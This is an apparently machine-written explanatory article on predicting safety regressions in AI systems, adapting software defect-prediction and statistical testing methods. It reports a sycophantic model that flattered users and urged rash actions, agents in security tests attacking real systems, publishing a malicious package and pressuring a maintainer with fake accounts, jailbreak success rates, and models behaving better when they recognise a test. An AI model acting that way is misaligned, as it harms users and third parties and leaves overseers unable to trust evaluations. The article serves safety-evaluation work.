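# Predicting safety regressions from changes to prompts, fine-tunes and agent tool configurations

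## The forecasting problem and where the method comes from

Regression prediction for AI systems means estimating, before release, whether a change will make a system behave worse. A *safety regression* is a rise in harmful or unauthorised behaviour compared with the version before the change. The change may be an edit to the system's written instructions, further training, or a new tool or permission for an agent (an AI system that acts through other software instead of only answering questions). The method comes from software engineering, where researchers since 2000 have fitted statistical models to a project's past code changes to predict which new ones will introduce bugs. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026, in training, prompting and tool configuration, illustrate what a forecast would have to catch.

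On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff could see the problem. They patched the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to the fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests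 measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch it.

The prompt case is Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of the bot added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok soon posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI described using ablations (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes) to narrow the cause to three lines. The first told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct,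 the second to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines together led the bot to echo hate speech already in a thread.

xAI had also edited Grok's main system prompt that week. Fortune (2025) reported new instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views that are substantiated. xAI blamed only the upstream update, and outsiders have little besides the company's word to judge how much each change contributed. After an earlier incident in May, xAI had promised that nobody would be able to modify Grok's prompts without review. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks the company had put in place. A code update that alters the prompt indirectly can easily bypass a review rule that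 covers only the prompt file.

The tool-configuration case comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude models in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs across four incidents, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. During one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the events closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*,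 adding that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had recklessly carried on. The company still held that none of it would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended.

This case fits the forecasting problem least well of the three. Anthropic was testing models rather than updating a live product, and nobody had recorded the open connection as a change. Any predictor that used the declared settings as input would have started with false information.

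### What changes, and why testing every change falls short

A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model with each conversation. Editing one takes minutes. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that such an edit can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update, and OpenAI used this approach to patch GPT-4o on the Sunday night.

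A fine-tune is extra training that alters the model itself. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals shape the model's behaviour, so adding thumbs-up data could matter a lot.

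A tool definition specifies something the model may request, such as a web search or a database query, usually by giving a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model only writes the request, and the software around it, usually called the harness, carries it out. The harness also supplies the model's prompts, tools and permissions and runs it as an agent. In the Claude incidents, the prompt's description of internet access did not match the access the harness provided, and the harness determined what the models could reach.

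One reason to forecast safety regressions is that running every safety test on every change would take a lot of time. Each of the seven Claude runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Suppose a test suite has 50 tasks of 20 hours each, and each task must be run five times because results vary. One pass through the suite then takes 5,000 hours of agent time, and a team that edits its prompt every day would need that much every day. Testing can also take people's time. At OpenAI, internal experts try out each new model by hand before launch, and for its most advanced models the company also brings in red teams, who try to provoke failures.

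Combining changes increases the amount of testing needed. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately and then merges them into a single model. If ten adjustments can each be included or left out, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, and the April update suggests that adjustments that pass tests individually may still fail when combined.

The right tests did not exist in these cases, so even an unlimited budget would not have helped much. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added such an exercise and thinks other gaps probably remain.

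Forecasts have a similar blind spot because a predictor learns from past failures that somebody noticed and recorded. If nobody recorded sycophancy as a failure, a model fitted to those records can't have learned to predict it specifically. The model may still pick up properties of a change that accompanied other kinds of failure, such as a new reward signal or an edit to shared upstream code. The realistic use of a risk score is to direct expensive tests and human attention towards the changes most likely to need them.

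### From code commits to risk scores

Programmers save their work as commits, which record a set of edits along with the author, the date and usually a message explaining the purpose. Mockus and Weiss (2000) estimated the risk of changes to the software of a large telephone switch, using measures such as the number of files and subsystems touched. They assessed whole work requests, each of which could include many edits. Kim, Whitehead and Zhang (2008), in *Classifying Software Changes*, assessed smaller units, the changes to a single file, which averaged about 20 lines compared with about 300 for a whole file. Across 12 open-source projects, their classifier labeled 78 percent of changes correctly and caught 60 percent of the buggy ones.

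*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), by Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, then covered more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects, using 14 measures of each change. Their models classified 68 percent of changes correctly and caught 64 percent of the defective ones. Kamei and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues had used a balanced sample of changes, while the 2013 study's test data kept the natural mix, in which defective changes are much rarer. The lower accuracy therefore does not mean the method is worse. Researchers now call the approach just-in-time defect prediction; "commit-level defect prediction" is a plainer name for it.

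*Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning* (Jiang, Shen and Gu, 2024) formally defines defect prediction as learning a function f that maps a commit to a label recording whether it was defective. The function is learned from N past commits x₁ … x_N, each with a known label yᵢ.

1. **Label past changes.** Researchers find the commits that fixed bugs and trace the repaired lines back to the commits that introduced them. Jiang and colleagues give an example from an Apache file-compression library. A commit of 8 January 2009 added a line that mishandled some stored names, and the developers repaired it on 17 May 2010. Only the repair reveals that the older commit was defective, sixteen months late.
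2. **Extract features.** A feature is a measurable property of a change that is known when the developer submits it, such as its size, its author or the words in it. Kim and colleagues treated every term in the code as a feature, so 700 changes to the Apache web server gave them 11,445 features.
3. **Fit a model.** Kamei and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight on each to get a number z and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting means choosing the weights that best match the labels.
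4. **Score new changes.** The fitted model gives each incoming change a probability, and a threshold turns that into a flag. Kamei and colleagues set theirs at 0.5.

### Measuring a predictor

Accuracy, the share of changes classified correctly, is a poor measure when harmful changes are rare. The invented results below illustrate this with 1,000 changes, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
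|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The predictor gets 885 of the 1,000 changes right, an accuracy of 88.5 percent. A rule that never flags anything would be 95 percent accurate but catch no harmful changes. Recall and precision are more useful measures. *Recall* is the share of harmful changes that the predictor flags (30 of 50, or 60 percent), and *precision* is the share of flagged changes that are harmful (30 of 125, or 24 percent). Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. At the extreme, flagging every change gives 100 percent recall.

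Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all changes that cause a failure, here 5 percent. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and a for the share of harmless changes that the predictor flags by mistake. Then

precision = rb / (rb + a(1 − b)).

The table uses r = 0.6 and a = 0.1. If the predictor keeps these values, raising the base rate to 20 percent increases precision to 60 percent, and lowering it to 2.5 percent reduces precision to about 13 percent.

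Both of those base rates occur in real projects. Defective changes made up about 20 percent of changes in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, and 2.5 percent in one of the commercial ones. *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* gives a range of 14.7 to 37.4 percent for six open-source projects and a figure below 14 percent for a proprietary one. For their open-source projects, Kamei and colleagues calculated that on a developer's typical day of 9.4 changes, the model flags about 3.4, of which 2.1 are false alarms, a tolerable number. On the commercial project with the 2.5 percent base rate, precision was very low. The model still beat random guessing by more than 20 percent there, but raising 2.5 percent by a fifth gives only 3 percent.

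Precision and recall each describe a predictor at a single threshold. Two further measures summarise its performance across all thresholds. *ROC-AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the predictor gave only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged", its ROC-AUC would be 0.75 at any base rate. This makes the measure useful for comparing projects, but it also means that a predictor with a good ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms when harmful changes are rare. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026), a recent study on code, reports a ROC-AUC of 0.809 over 11 Apache projects, in a test that fed commits to the predictor as a stream.

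*PR-AUC* summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing scores about the base rate. Kim and colleagues' recall-precision curves illustrate this. In the Bugzilla project, 73.7 percent of changes counted as buggy, so random flags were right 73.7 percent of the time at every level of recall. (The figure is inflated because developers also logged new features in the bug tracker.) The trained classifier reached about 95 percent precision when it caught only a fifth of the buggy changes. A PR-AUC of 0.30 would therefore be far worse than guessing on Bugzilla, but six times better than guessing for the 1,000 changes in the table.

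### How far the analogy with code carries

Much of the method transfers easily. A team that keeps its prompts, training data and tool settings under version control has the same kind of data as a software project: the text before and after each edit, who made it, when, and its stated purpose. When failures surface later, people search the history for a cause. Kim and colleagues' classifier treated source code as a collection of words, so it did not depend on the programming language and could in principle take an edited prompt instead. This is an argument by analogy and gives no evidence of how accurate the result would be.

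There may also be too little data. Kamei and colleagues had a quarter of a million changes. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, each combining many smaller adjustments. A company with full internal records has far more data than an outsider, but probably still far less than a large software project.

The analogy is weaker where outputs vary from run to run. A faulty line of code is either in the program or not, and the same input will usually trigger the same failure. An AI model can behave differently each time. In one of Anthropic's incident runs, an internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped attacking. When Anthropic restarted the run from intermediate points, the model continued the attack in most of the replays, so the original run alone would have made it seem more restrained than it was. In a simulated version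 of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The label on a change to an AI system therefore has to rest on the difference between the rates before and after the change, and estimating those rates takes repeated runs.

A change can also cause a failure in a part it doesn't touch. In a software example from Hesamolhokama and colleagues, a commit only moves a file to another folder, but the program no longer builds because a second, unchanged file still refers to the old location. A developer can trace that broken reference back to the move, but there is no comparable link between a thumbs-up signal and a chatbot that encourages rash decisions. xAI had to find its three lines by experiment, and OpenAI could say only that each of its merged changes "may have played a part". Software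 developers can also trace the repaired lines to the commit at fault. OpenAI's remedy made the cause harder to identify because restoring an entire earlier model undoes every change at once.

Finally, the supplier may replace the underlying model. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, so people who relied on ChatGPT that weekend had a different system without having changed anything. The same can happen to a company that builds its product on someone else's model. The company's change log would show no edit, so a predictor that scores only the company's edits would miss the change. If an engineer also adjusted the prompt that week, the company may wrongly attribute a regression to that adjustment and record it as harmful in the predictor's training data.

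## Defining a regression and separating it from chance variation

A company can neither blame an edit for a regression nor clear it without knowing what else differed between the old version and the new one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines an agent by four parts: its prompt, its tools, its language model and its orchestration logic, the code that decides which step comes next. The model part includes the version and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word. A safety comparison also depends on the agent's permissions and on the tests. The record for each change therefore needs:

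- the model's exact version (a supplier can redirect a name like "GPT-4o-mini" to a newer model, while "GPT-4o-mini-2024-07-18" stays fixed);
- the whole prompt as the model receives it, including any text that software adds, such as a default system message or the date;
- every tool definition, with the permissions and network access the agent really has, which in Anthropic's incidents differed from what the prompt stated;
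- the sampling settings, the limit on output length, and the software that runs the model, with its configuration;
- the test items, and the version and instructions of any model that grades the answers.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a supplier's new model version, an edited prompt template or an update to the documents a system searches can alter behaviour with no visible code change.

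The software that runs the model is probably the easiest item to forget. Many recent open models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. Operators can speed up such a model by changing one line of configuration so that it uses fewer experts per token. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this weakens refusals by sending 472 harmful requests to each model, first with its usual number of experts per token and then with fewer. An automated grader, Llama Guard 3, labelled every reply safe or harmful. The share labelled harmful is the *attack success rate*.

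In one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, using three experts instead of four raised the attack success rate from 46.6 to 65.0 percent when requests came inside a jailbreak, a text that told the model not to refuse. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by less than one point, so a team that checked only accuracy would have seen almost no change. Because this was a change to a serving setting, the result can't be used to estimate how often edits to prompts, fine-tunes or tools cause regressions, but the same measurement method applies directly to those edits.

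### Changes that ship together

Even with a perfect record, a team cannot separate the effects of two changes released together. Suppose it releases a prompt edit and a new tool at the same time, and the unsafe rate rises by 4 points. The edit may have added all 4 points, or it may have added 6 while the tool removed 2, or the two may be harmful only in combination. Each of these explanations fits the rates measured before and after the release. To tell them apart, the team needs to test two versions that nobody released, one with only the edit and one with only the tool. It can build those later only if it still has every part, including the supplier's old model.

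A single edit can also combine several changes. In the experiments on automatic prompt revision in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), the first revision changed on average 4.3 of a prompt's five sections. Removing experts can also have two effects at once, because on some models it shrinks the combined weight of the remaining experts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues built artificial versions to separate the two effects. Shrinking the weight while keeping every expert raised the attack success rate on all three of the affected models they examined. Removing experts while restoring the weight raised it only on Qwen1.5.

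### Counting flips

A regression, stated statistically, is a rise in the true rate of unsafe results on a given kind of request. The team sees only a sample of results, so it needs a way to judge whether a measured rise could be chance. McNemar's test, published in 1947, does this for two versions that answer the same items:

1. Run both versions on the same test items, with the same settings and the same grader.
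2. Set aside every item that got the same label both times. Count the items that turned from safe to unsafe (w, for worse) and those that turned from unsafe to safe (s).
3. Calculate the net change in the unsafe rate, (w − s)/n, where n is the number of items.
4. Suppose the change made no difference overall. Each flipped item was then as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that w + s fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real flips did.

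With m = w + s flips and the larger count called x, the exact two-sided value is

p = 2 × [C(m, x) + C(m, x+1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ,

capped at 1, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Researchers usually treat p below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

Qwen3-30B normally uses eight experts. When it used four, its replies to 8 of the 472 plain requests changed from safe to unsafe, and 2 changed from unsafe to safe. If using fewer experts had no effect on safety, the direction of each change would be like a fair coin toss. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them include eight or more heads, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 56/1,024 = 0.109. Although the number of harmful replies doubled from 6 to 12, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. Twice as many test items with the same proportions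 (16 worse, 4 better) would have given p = 0.012.

| Compared with the first run of the original model | Requests | Turned unsafe | Turned safe | Net change (points) | p |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B, 4 of 8 experts | plain | 8 | 2 | +1.3 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-30B, 2 of 8 experts | plain | 147 | 4 | +30.3 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Qwen3-30B, unchanged, run again | plain | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 3 of 4 experts | jailbreak | 101 | 14 | +18.4 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
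| Qwen1.5-MoE, unchanged, run again | jailbreak | 9 | 11 | −0.4 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, unchanged, run again | jailbreak | 3 | 20 | −3.6 | 0.0005 |

The split of 147 to 4 shows decisively that the labels changed, but not that Qwen3 became more harmful. With two experts, the model had largely stopped working. Its score on school maths problems fell from 93 to 3 percent, and 67 of the 147 replies newly labelled harmful were mostly repeated phrases. A second automated grader found that the rate of harmful replies rose by only 1.5 points. The evidence for Qwen1.5 is much stronger. None of its 101 replies newly labelled harmful were repetitive text, the second grader found a rise of 16.5 points, and human annotators who counted only clearly harmful replies found a rise of 13.6. A team that switched graders between the old version and the new one could easily mistake differences this large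 between graders for a regression.

Testing the versions on the same items cancels variation that they share. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also ran Qwen1.5 with random sampling, under three different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). The original model's attack success rate was 53.8, 49.6 and 39.0 percent. Using fewer experts raised the rate by 17.2, 16.5 and 17.6 points over the original run with the same seed. Comparing runs with different seeds could have given a rise of anywhere from about 3 to 32 points.

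In the last row of the table, DeepSeek-MoE-16B had not changed between the two runs, yet the test reported a highly significant difference. When a graphics chip processes requests together, the outputs can vary slightly from run to run, even if the model always picks its most likely word. The attack success rate was unusually high in the first run and lower in all four reruns. Cutting the model to four of its six experts therefore seemed to lower the rate by 0.6 points compared with the first run, but raised it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs. A team should rerun the old version several times before trusting a comparison. Variation between reruns was a minor problem for the seven models in the main study, where 4 of 84 comparisons fell below p = 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

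Running more tests also increases the chance of a false alarm. A team that makes 21 comparisons at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing changed. Holm's correction, which both Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues and Bhardwaj use, checks the p-values from smallest to largest against thresholds that become less strict. With 21 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/21, or 0.0024, the next below 0.05/20, and so on until one fails.

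A p-value above 0.05 does not prove that a change is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a rise in harmful responses. A team can instead decide beforehand on the largest rise it would accept, then check that the upper limit of the plausible range for the true rise is below that margin. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for their remedy, which keeps all the experts running for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply. They set a margin of 3 percentage points and tested 889 new requests. The remedy passed on two models, with upper limits of 1.8 and 2.1 points. It failed on the third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the measured rise was 2.6 points but the upper limit was 4.4. The right margin depends on the starting rate. Qwen3 complied with only 1.3 percent of plain requests, so a 3-point margin would allow its harmful rate to more than triple.

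### When the average stays still

McNemar's test detects a net change, so it can miss an update that breaks some items and repairs as many others. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models over up to three rounds, then compared the original and final prompts item by item. When the task was to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay, GPT-4o-mini's correct answers fell only from 35 to 34 out of 49, but 17 answers had changed, 8 from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. In five of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net difference.

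Most of these tasks measure accuracy. In the one closest to safety, the model had to remove private details from a request before passing it to an outside system. The score combined the usefulness of the final answer and the amount of private information leaked. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate on this task rose by 10.5 points, but 3 of the 21 requests that previously passed now failed. Those three failures may matter more to a privacy team than the overall gain.

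Some of this movement is noise, and rerunning an unchanged setup shows roughly how much. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following items, one result changed, while editing a prompt for the same task changed ten. The comparison is rough because the two runs began from different prompts. The expert study offers a cleaner one. On plain requests to Qwen1.5, using fewer experts turned 14 safe replies unsafe and 14 unsafe replies safe, so the net change was zero despite 28 flips. Rerunning the unchanged model flipped only 9 labels, and a test on the number of flips gave a probability of about 2 in 100,000 that such an excess would arise by chance.

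So a team should report w and s separately, look at the items behind w, and test each kind of harm on its own. Otherwise an edit that fixes ten answers about software piracy and breaks ten about self-harm will seem neutral.

The evaluation must also exclude any items used to write the edit. Across the 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the questions used for feedback and by 5.2 points on questions held back. In a separate trial, showing the optimiser the test questions raised the final score from 73 to 95 percent. If engineers tune a prompt against a safety score, that score will probably overstate the prompt's safety in the same way.

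### Rare harms

If a harm occurs at rate q, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1 percent and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean run of 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 failures a day on a service that handles a million conversations daily. In general, n clean trials put the 95 percent upper limit on q near 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

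Comparing two versions is harder still. Five flips in one direction and none in the other give p = 0.0625, so McNemar's test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than six flips. Suppose a change raises a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A set of 472 items would then contain fewer than five failures on average, and the test would usually miss a tenfold increase. Bhardwaj gives a formula for the number of runs each version needs when the runs are independent:

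n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. Setting z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing a real regression. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 percent then takes about 215 runs per version. Detecting a rise in the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes more than 25,000 runs per version.

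Harder tests give more information because they produce more failures. Qwen1.5's starting failure rate was 7.6 percent on plain requests and 46.6 percent under the jailbreak, which made the effect of using fewer experts obvious. On plain requests, that effect had cancelled out. However, a stress test measures a different behaviour from ordinary use. With four experts, Qwen3 complied slightly more often with plain requests but clearly less often under the same jailbreak, where 2 items got worse and 34 got better.

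### Agents: repeated runs and replays

Because an agent takes many steps, a small difference early in a run can change what it does later. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If every run carried that 21 percent risk, a single run would show no unsanctioned actions 79 percent of the time, and five runs would show none 31 percent of the time. A tester would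 need 13 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Repeated runs of one task do not replace a variety of tasks. Ten runs on each of 50 tasks give 500 results, but these are not independent, because anything peculiar about a task affects all ten of its runs. It is safer to calculate each task's unsafe rate under both versions, then count how many tasks got worse and how many got better. The coin-toss calculation applies to those counts as before.

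Because agent runs are expensive, Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must behave acceptably at least 85 percent of the time. If 45 of 50 runs are acceptable, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is roughly 79 to 96 percent. This includes the threshold, so the result is inconclusive and the team needs more runs. If 180 of 200 are acceptable, the interval starts just above 85 percent and the agent passes. In comparisons of two versions, a "fail" requires both a significant p-value and a drop at least as large as a minimum chosen in advance.

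A sequential test saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. Doing this with an ordinary test raises the risk of a false alarm, because every extra look is another chance of one. The version Bhardwaj adapts dates from the 1940s. Suppose a pass rate of 90 percent is acceptable and 80 percent is a regression. The score starts at zero. Each good run adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, and each bad run adds ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693. With the same error rates as before, testing stops with a pass when the score reaches −2.25 and with a fail when it reaches +2.89. Starting from zero, twenty good runs in a row are enough for a pass, and five bad ones in a row for a fail. By Bhardwaj's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90 or 80 percent, against about 100 for an ordinary test of fixed size. In his experiments the saving was 78 percent.

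But this test compares the agent with a fixed standard, so an agent that slips from 97 to 91 percent would probably pass. To catch regressions as defined here, a team still has to compare the new version with the old one.

For failures that have already happened, a recording can replace some of the live runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a method that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can replay the incident with chosen steps running live on new code while the others return their recorded results. Chawla and Koul tried this on six failures, including one in which a trading agent read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock on a request for about $1,000. In all six cases, the replay test failed on the faulty tool, passed once the tool had a guard, and still passed after harmless edits.

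That result is encouraging for tool changes, but small. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and checks together, and a fixed script stood in for the model. Replay is also inherently limited for prompts and fine-tunes, because the recorded answers came from the old version. Testing a new prompt or fine-tune means running the model live, which again requires repeated runs.

### Models that recognise a test

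All of these methods assume that a model behaves roughly the same in tests as in use. When UK AISI replayed the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from awareness of the test. In separate tests of whether models sabotage safety research, UK AISI also could not rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

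A before-and-after comparison can make a serious regression look like an improvement if the new version recognises more tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. The old version recognises 10 percent of tests and misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest, so its measured rate is 0.9 × 20 = 18 percent. The new version recognises 60 percent of tests and misbehaves in 30 percent of the rest, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 30 = 12 percent. Adding test items shrinks the p-value and makes the team more confident in the wrong answer.

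The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated versions of the July incident, the model often attacked people after concluding, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

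A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one for labelling past changes. For each version, a team can record the share of test runs in which the model mentioned being tested, and doubt a "clean" label if that share jumped after the change. This check misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so.

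## Labelling past changes when blame is uncertain and failures surface late

A before-and-after comparison can show that a release made a system less safe, but a predictor learns from individual changes, and each change needs a label that records whether it caused a failure. Software developers usually record what they repaired, but not which earlier commit broke it. Most public datasets for defect prediction get their labels from SZZ, an algorithm that works backwards from the repairs.

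### How SZZ finds a commit to blame

SZZ takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has four steps:

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs. The algorithm looks for numbers in each commit message and matches them to reports in the project's bug tracker. It then makes four checks, for example whether the message repeats the report's title and whether the tracker assigns the bug to the commit's author. Two positive checks are enough, or one if the message also contains a word like "fix".
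2. List the lines that each fix altered or deleted.
3. Look up the last earlier commit that touched each of those lines. Version-control software keeps this history, and the Git command that shows it is called "blame".
4. Compare dates. A commit made before somebody reported the bug counts as a cause. A later commit counts only if it was itself an incomplete repair or also caused a different bug.

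If a fix alters three lines that came from three different commits, all three can end up with a "harmful" label.

The method assumes that the lines a repair changes are the lines that caused the bug. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, give the counterexample of a function that doesn't check its inputs. The repair adds a check and deletes nothing, so there is no old line to trace. Other repairs also tidy up comments or rename things, and the algorithm then traces lines unrelated to the bug.

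Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, measured the effect of these errors in 38 Apache projects. Some errors came from mistaking other numbers in commit messages for bug numbers. An Apache Nutch developer had filed a test report numbered 1, so SZZ could treat any commit by that developer with a "1" in its message as a bug fix. In the Parquet project, GitHub pull request numbers looked like bug numbers, and SZZ produced more than four false links for every correct one.

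Far more of the error came from mislabelled bug reports. Herbold and colleagues checked all 11,295 reports that developers had filed as bugs and mentioned in commits. In the median project, 42.3 percent did not describe bugs and were mostly requests for improvements. As a result, SZZ found 87 percent of the real bug fixes but added 81 false ones for every 100 real ones, so only about half of the commits it identified as fixes had fixed a bug.

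These mistakes carry over into the next stage. SZZ found 92 percent of the bug-inducing commits in the reference set, but about half the commits it identified were false positives. Herbold and colleagues built that set with an improved version of SZZ, which used the checked reports and ignored edits to comments, spacing and tests. They thought it impossible to establish the true causes of thousands of bugs by hand, so the set only approximates them. They found 20 fixes whose messages named the change responsible, and the improved version picked the right commit for 16 of them. In the other four, someone had edited the faulty line again before the repair, and the improved version picked that later edit instead.

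Even with all the automatic improvements to tracing, there were about 70 false bug-inducing commits for every 100 true ones when nobody manually checked the reports. An AI team could easily have the same problem, since users may report a complaint about tone or a disagreement with company policy as a safety failure.

Labelling errors also distort the base rate. With the improved labels, 5.2 percent of commits in the median project introduced a bug. Kamei and colleagues, who used the original SZZ, counted about 20 percent in their open-source projects. Those were different projects, so labelling explains only part of the gap, but a published base rate still depends on how the commits were labelled.

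### Which errors hurt the predictor

*The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared four of the many variants of SZZ on 126,526 changes from ten Apache projects. Of these, AG-SZZ ignores comments, blank lines and formatting. MA-SZZ also handles merges of parallel versions, and RA-SZZ adds a filter for refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Fan and colleagues trained predictors on each variant's labels, then tested them all against RA-SZZ's labels, which they considered the cleanest.

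Up to 44 percent of the original SZZ's "harmful" labels were false by that standard, yet the predictors trained on them scored about as well as the baseline. However, those predictors wasted 9 to 10 percent more of the developers' inspection effort, measured in lines of code. The original SZZ tends to label large changes as harmful, so its predictors learned to flag large changes, which take longer to read. AG-SZZ, which missed about 30 percent of the harmful changes, did more damage. Predictors trained on its labels scored 1 to 5 percent lower on ROC-AUC and two related measures. The MA-SZZ labels did not considerably lower the scores or increase wasted effort.

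The RA-SZZ labels that Fan and colleagues used as a reference may be unreliable. Risse and Böhme later tested the same variants on 243 Apache bugs whose causes other researchers had verified by hand. The original SZZ had a precision of 41 percent and a recall of 58 percent, while RA-SZZ had only 24 and 36 percent. If RA-SZZ labels are that poor, Fan and colleagues measured agreement with a flawed labeller, so the true effect of each variant's errors is uncertain.

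Herbold and colleagues studied models that predict which files are faulty. They found that wrong labels in the training data made no significant difference to how much money the models could save, but those in the test data could change the results considerably. A team that can check only some labels by hand should therefore start with the ones it will use for testing.

### Agents that search the history

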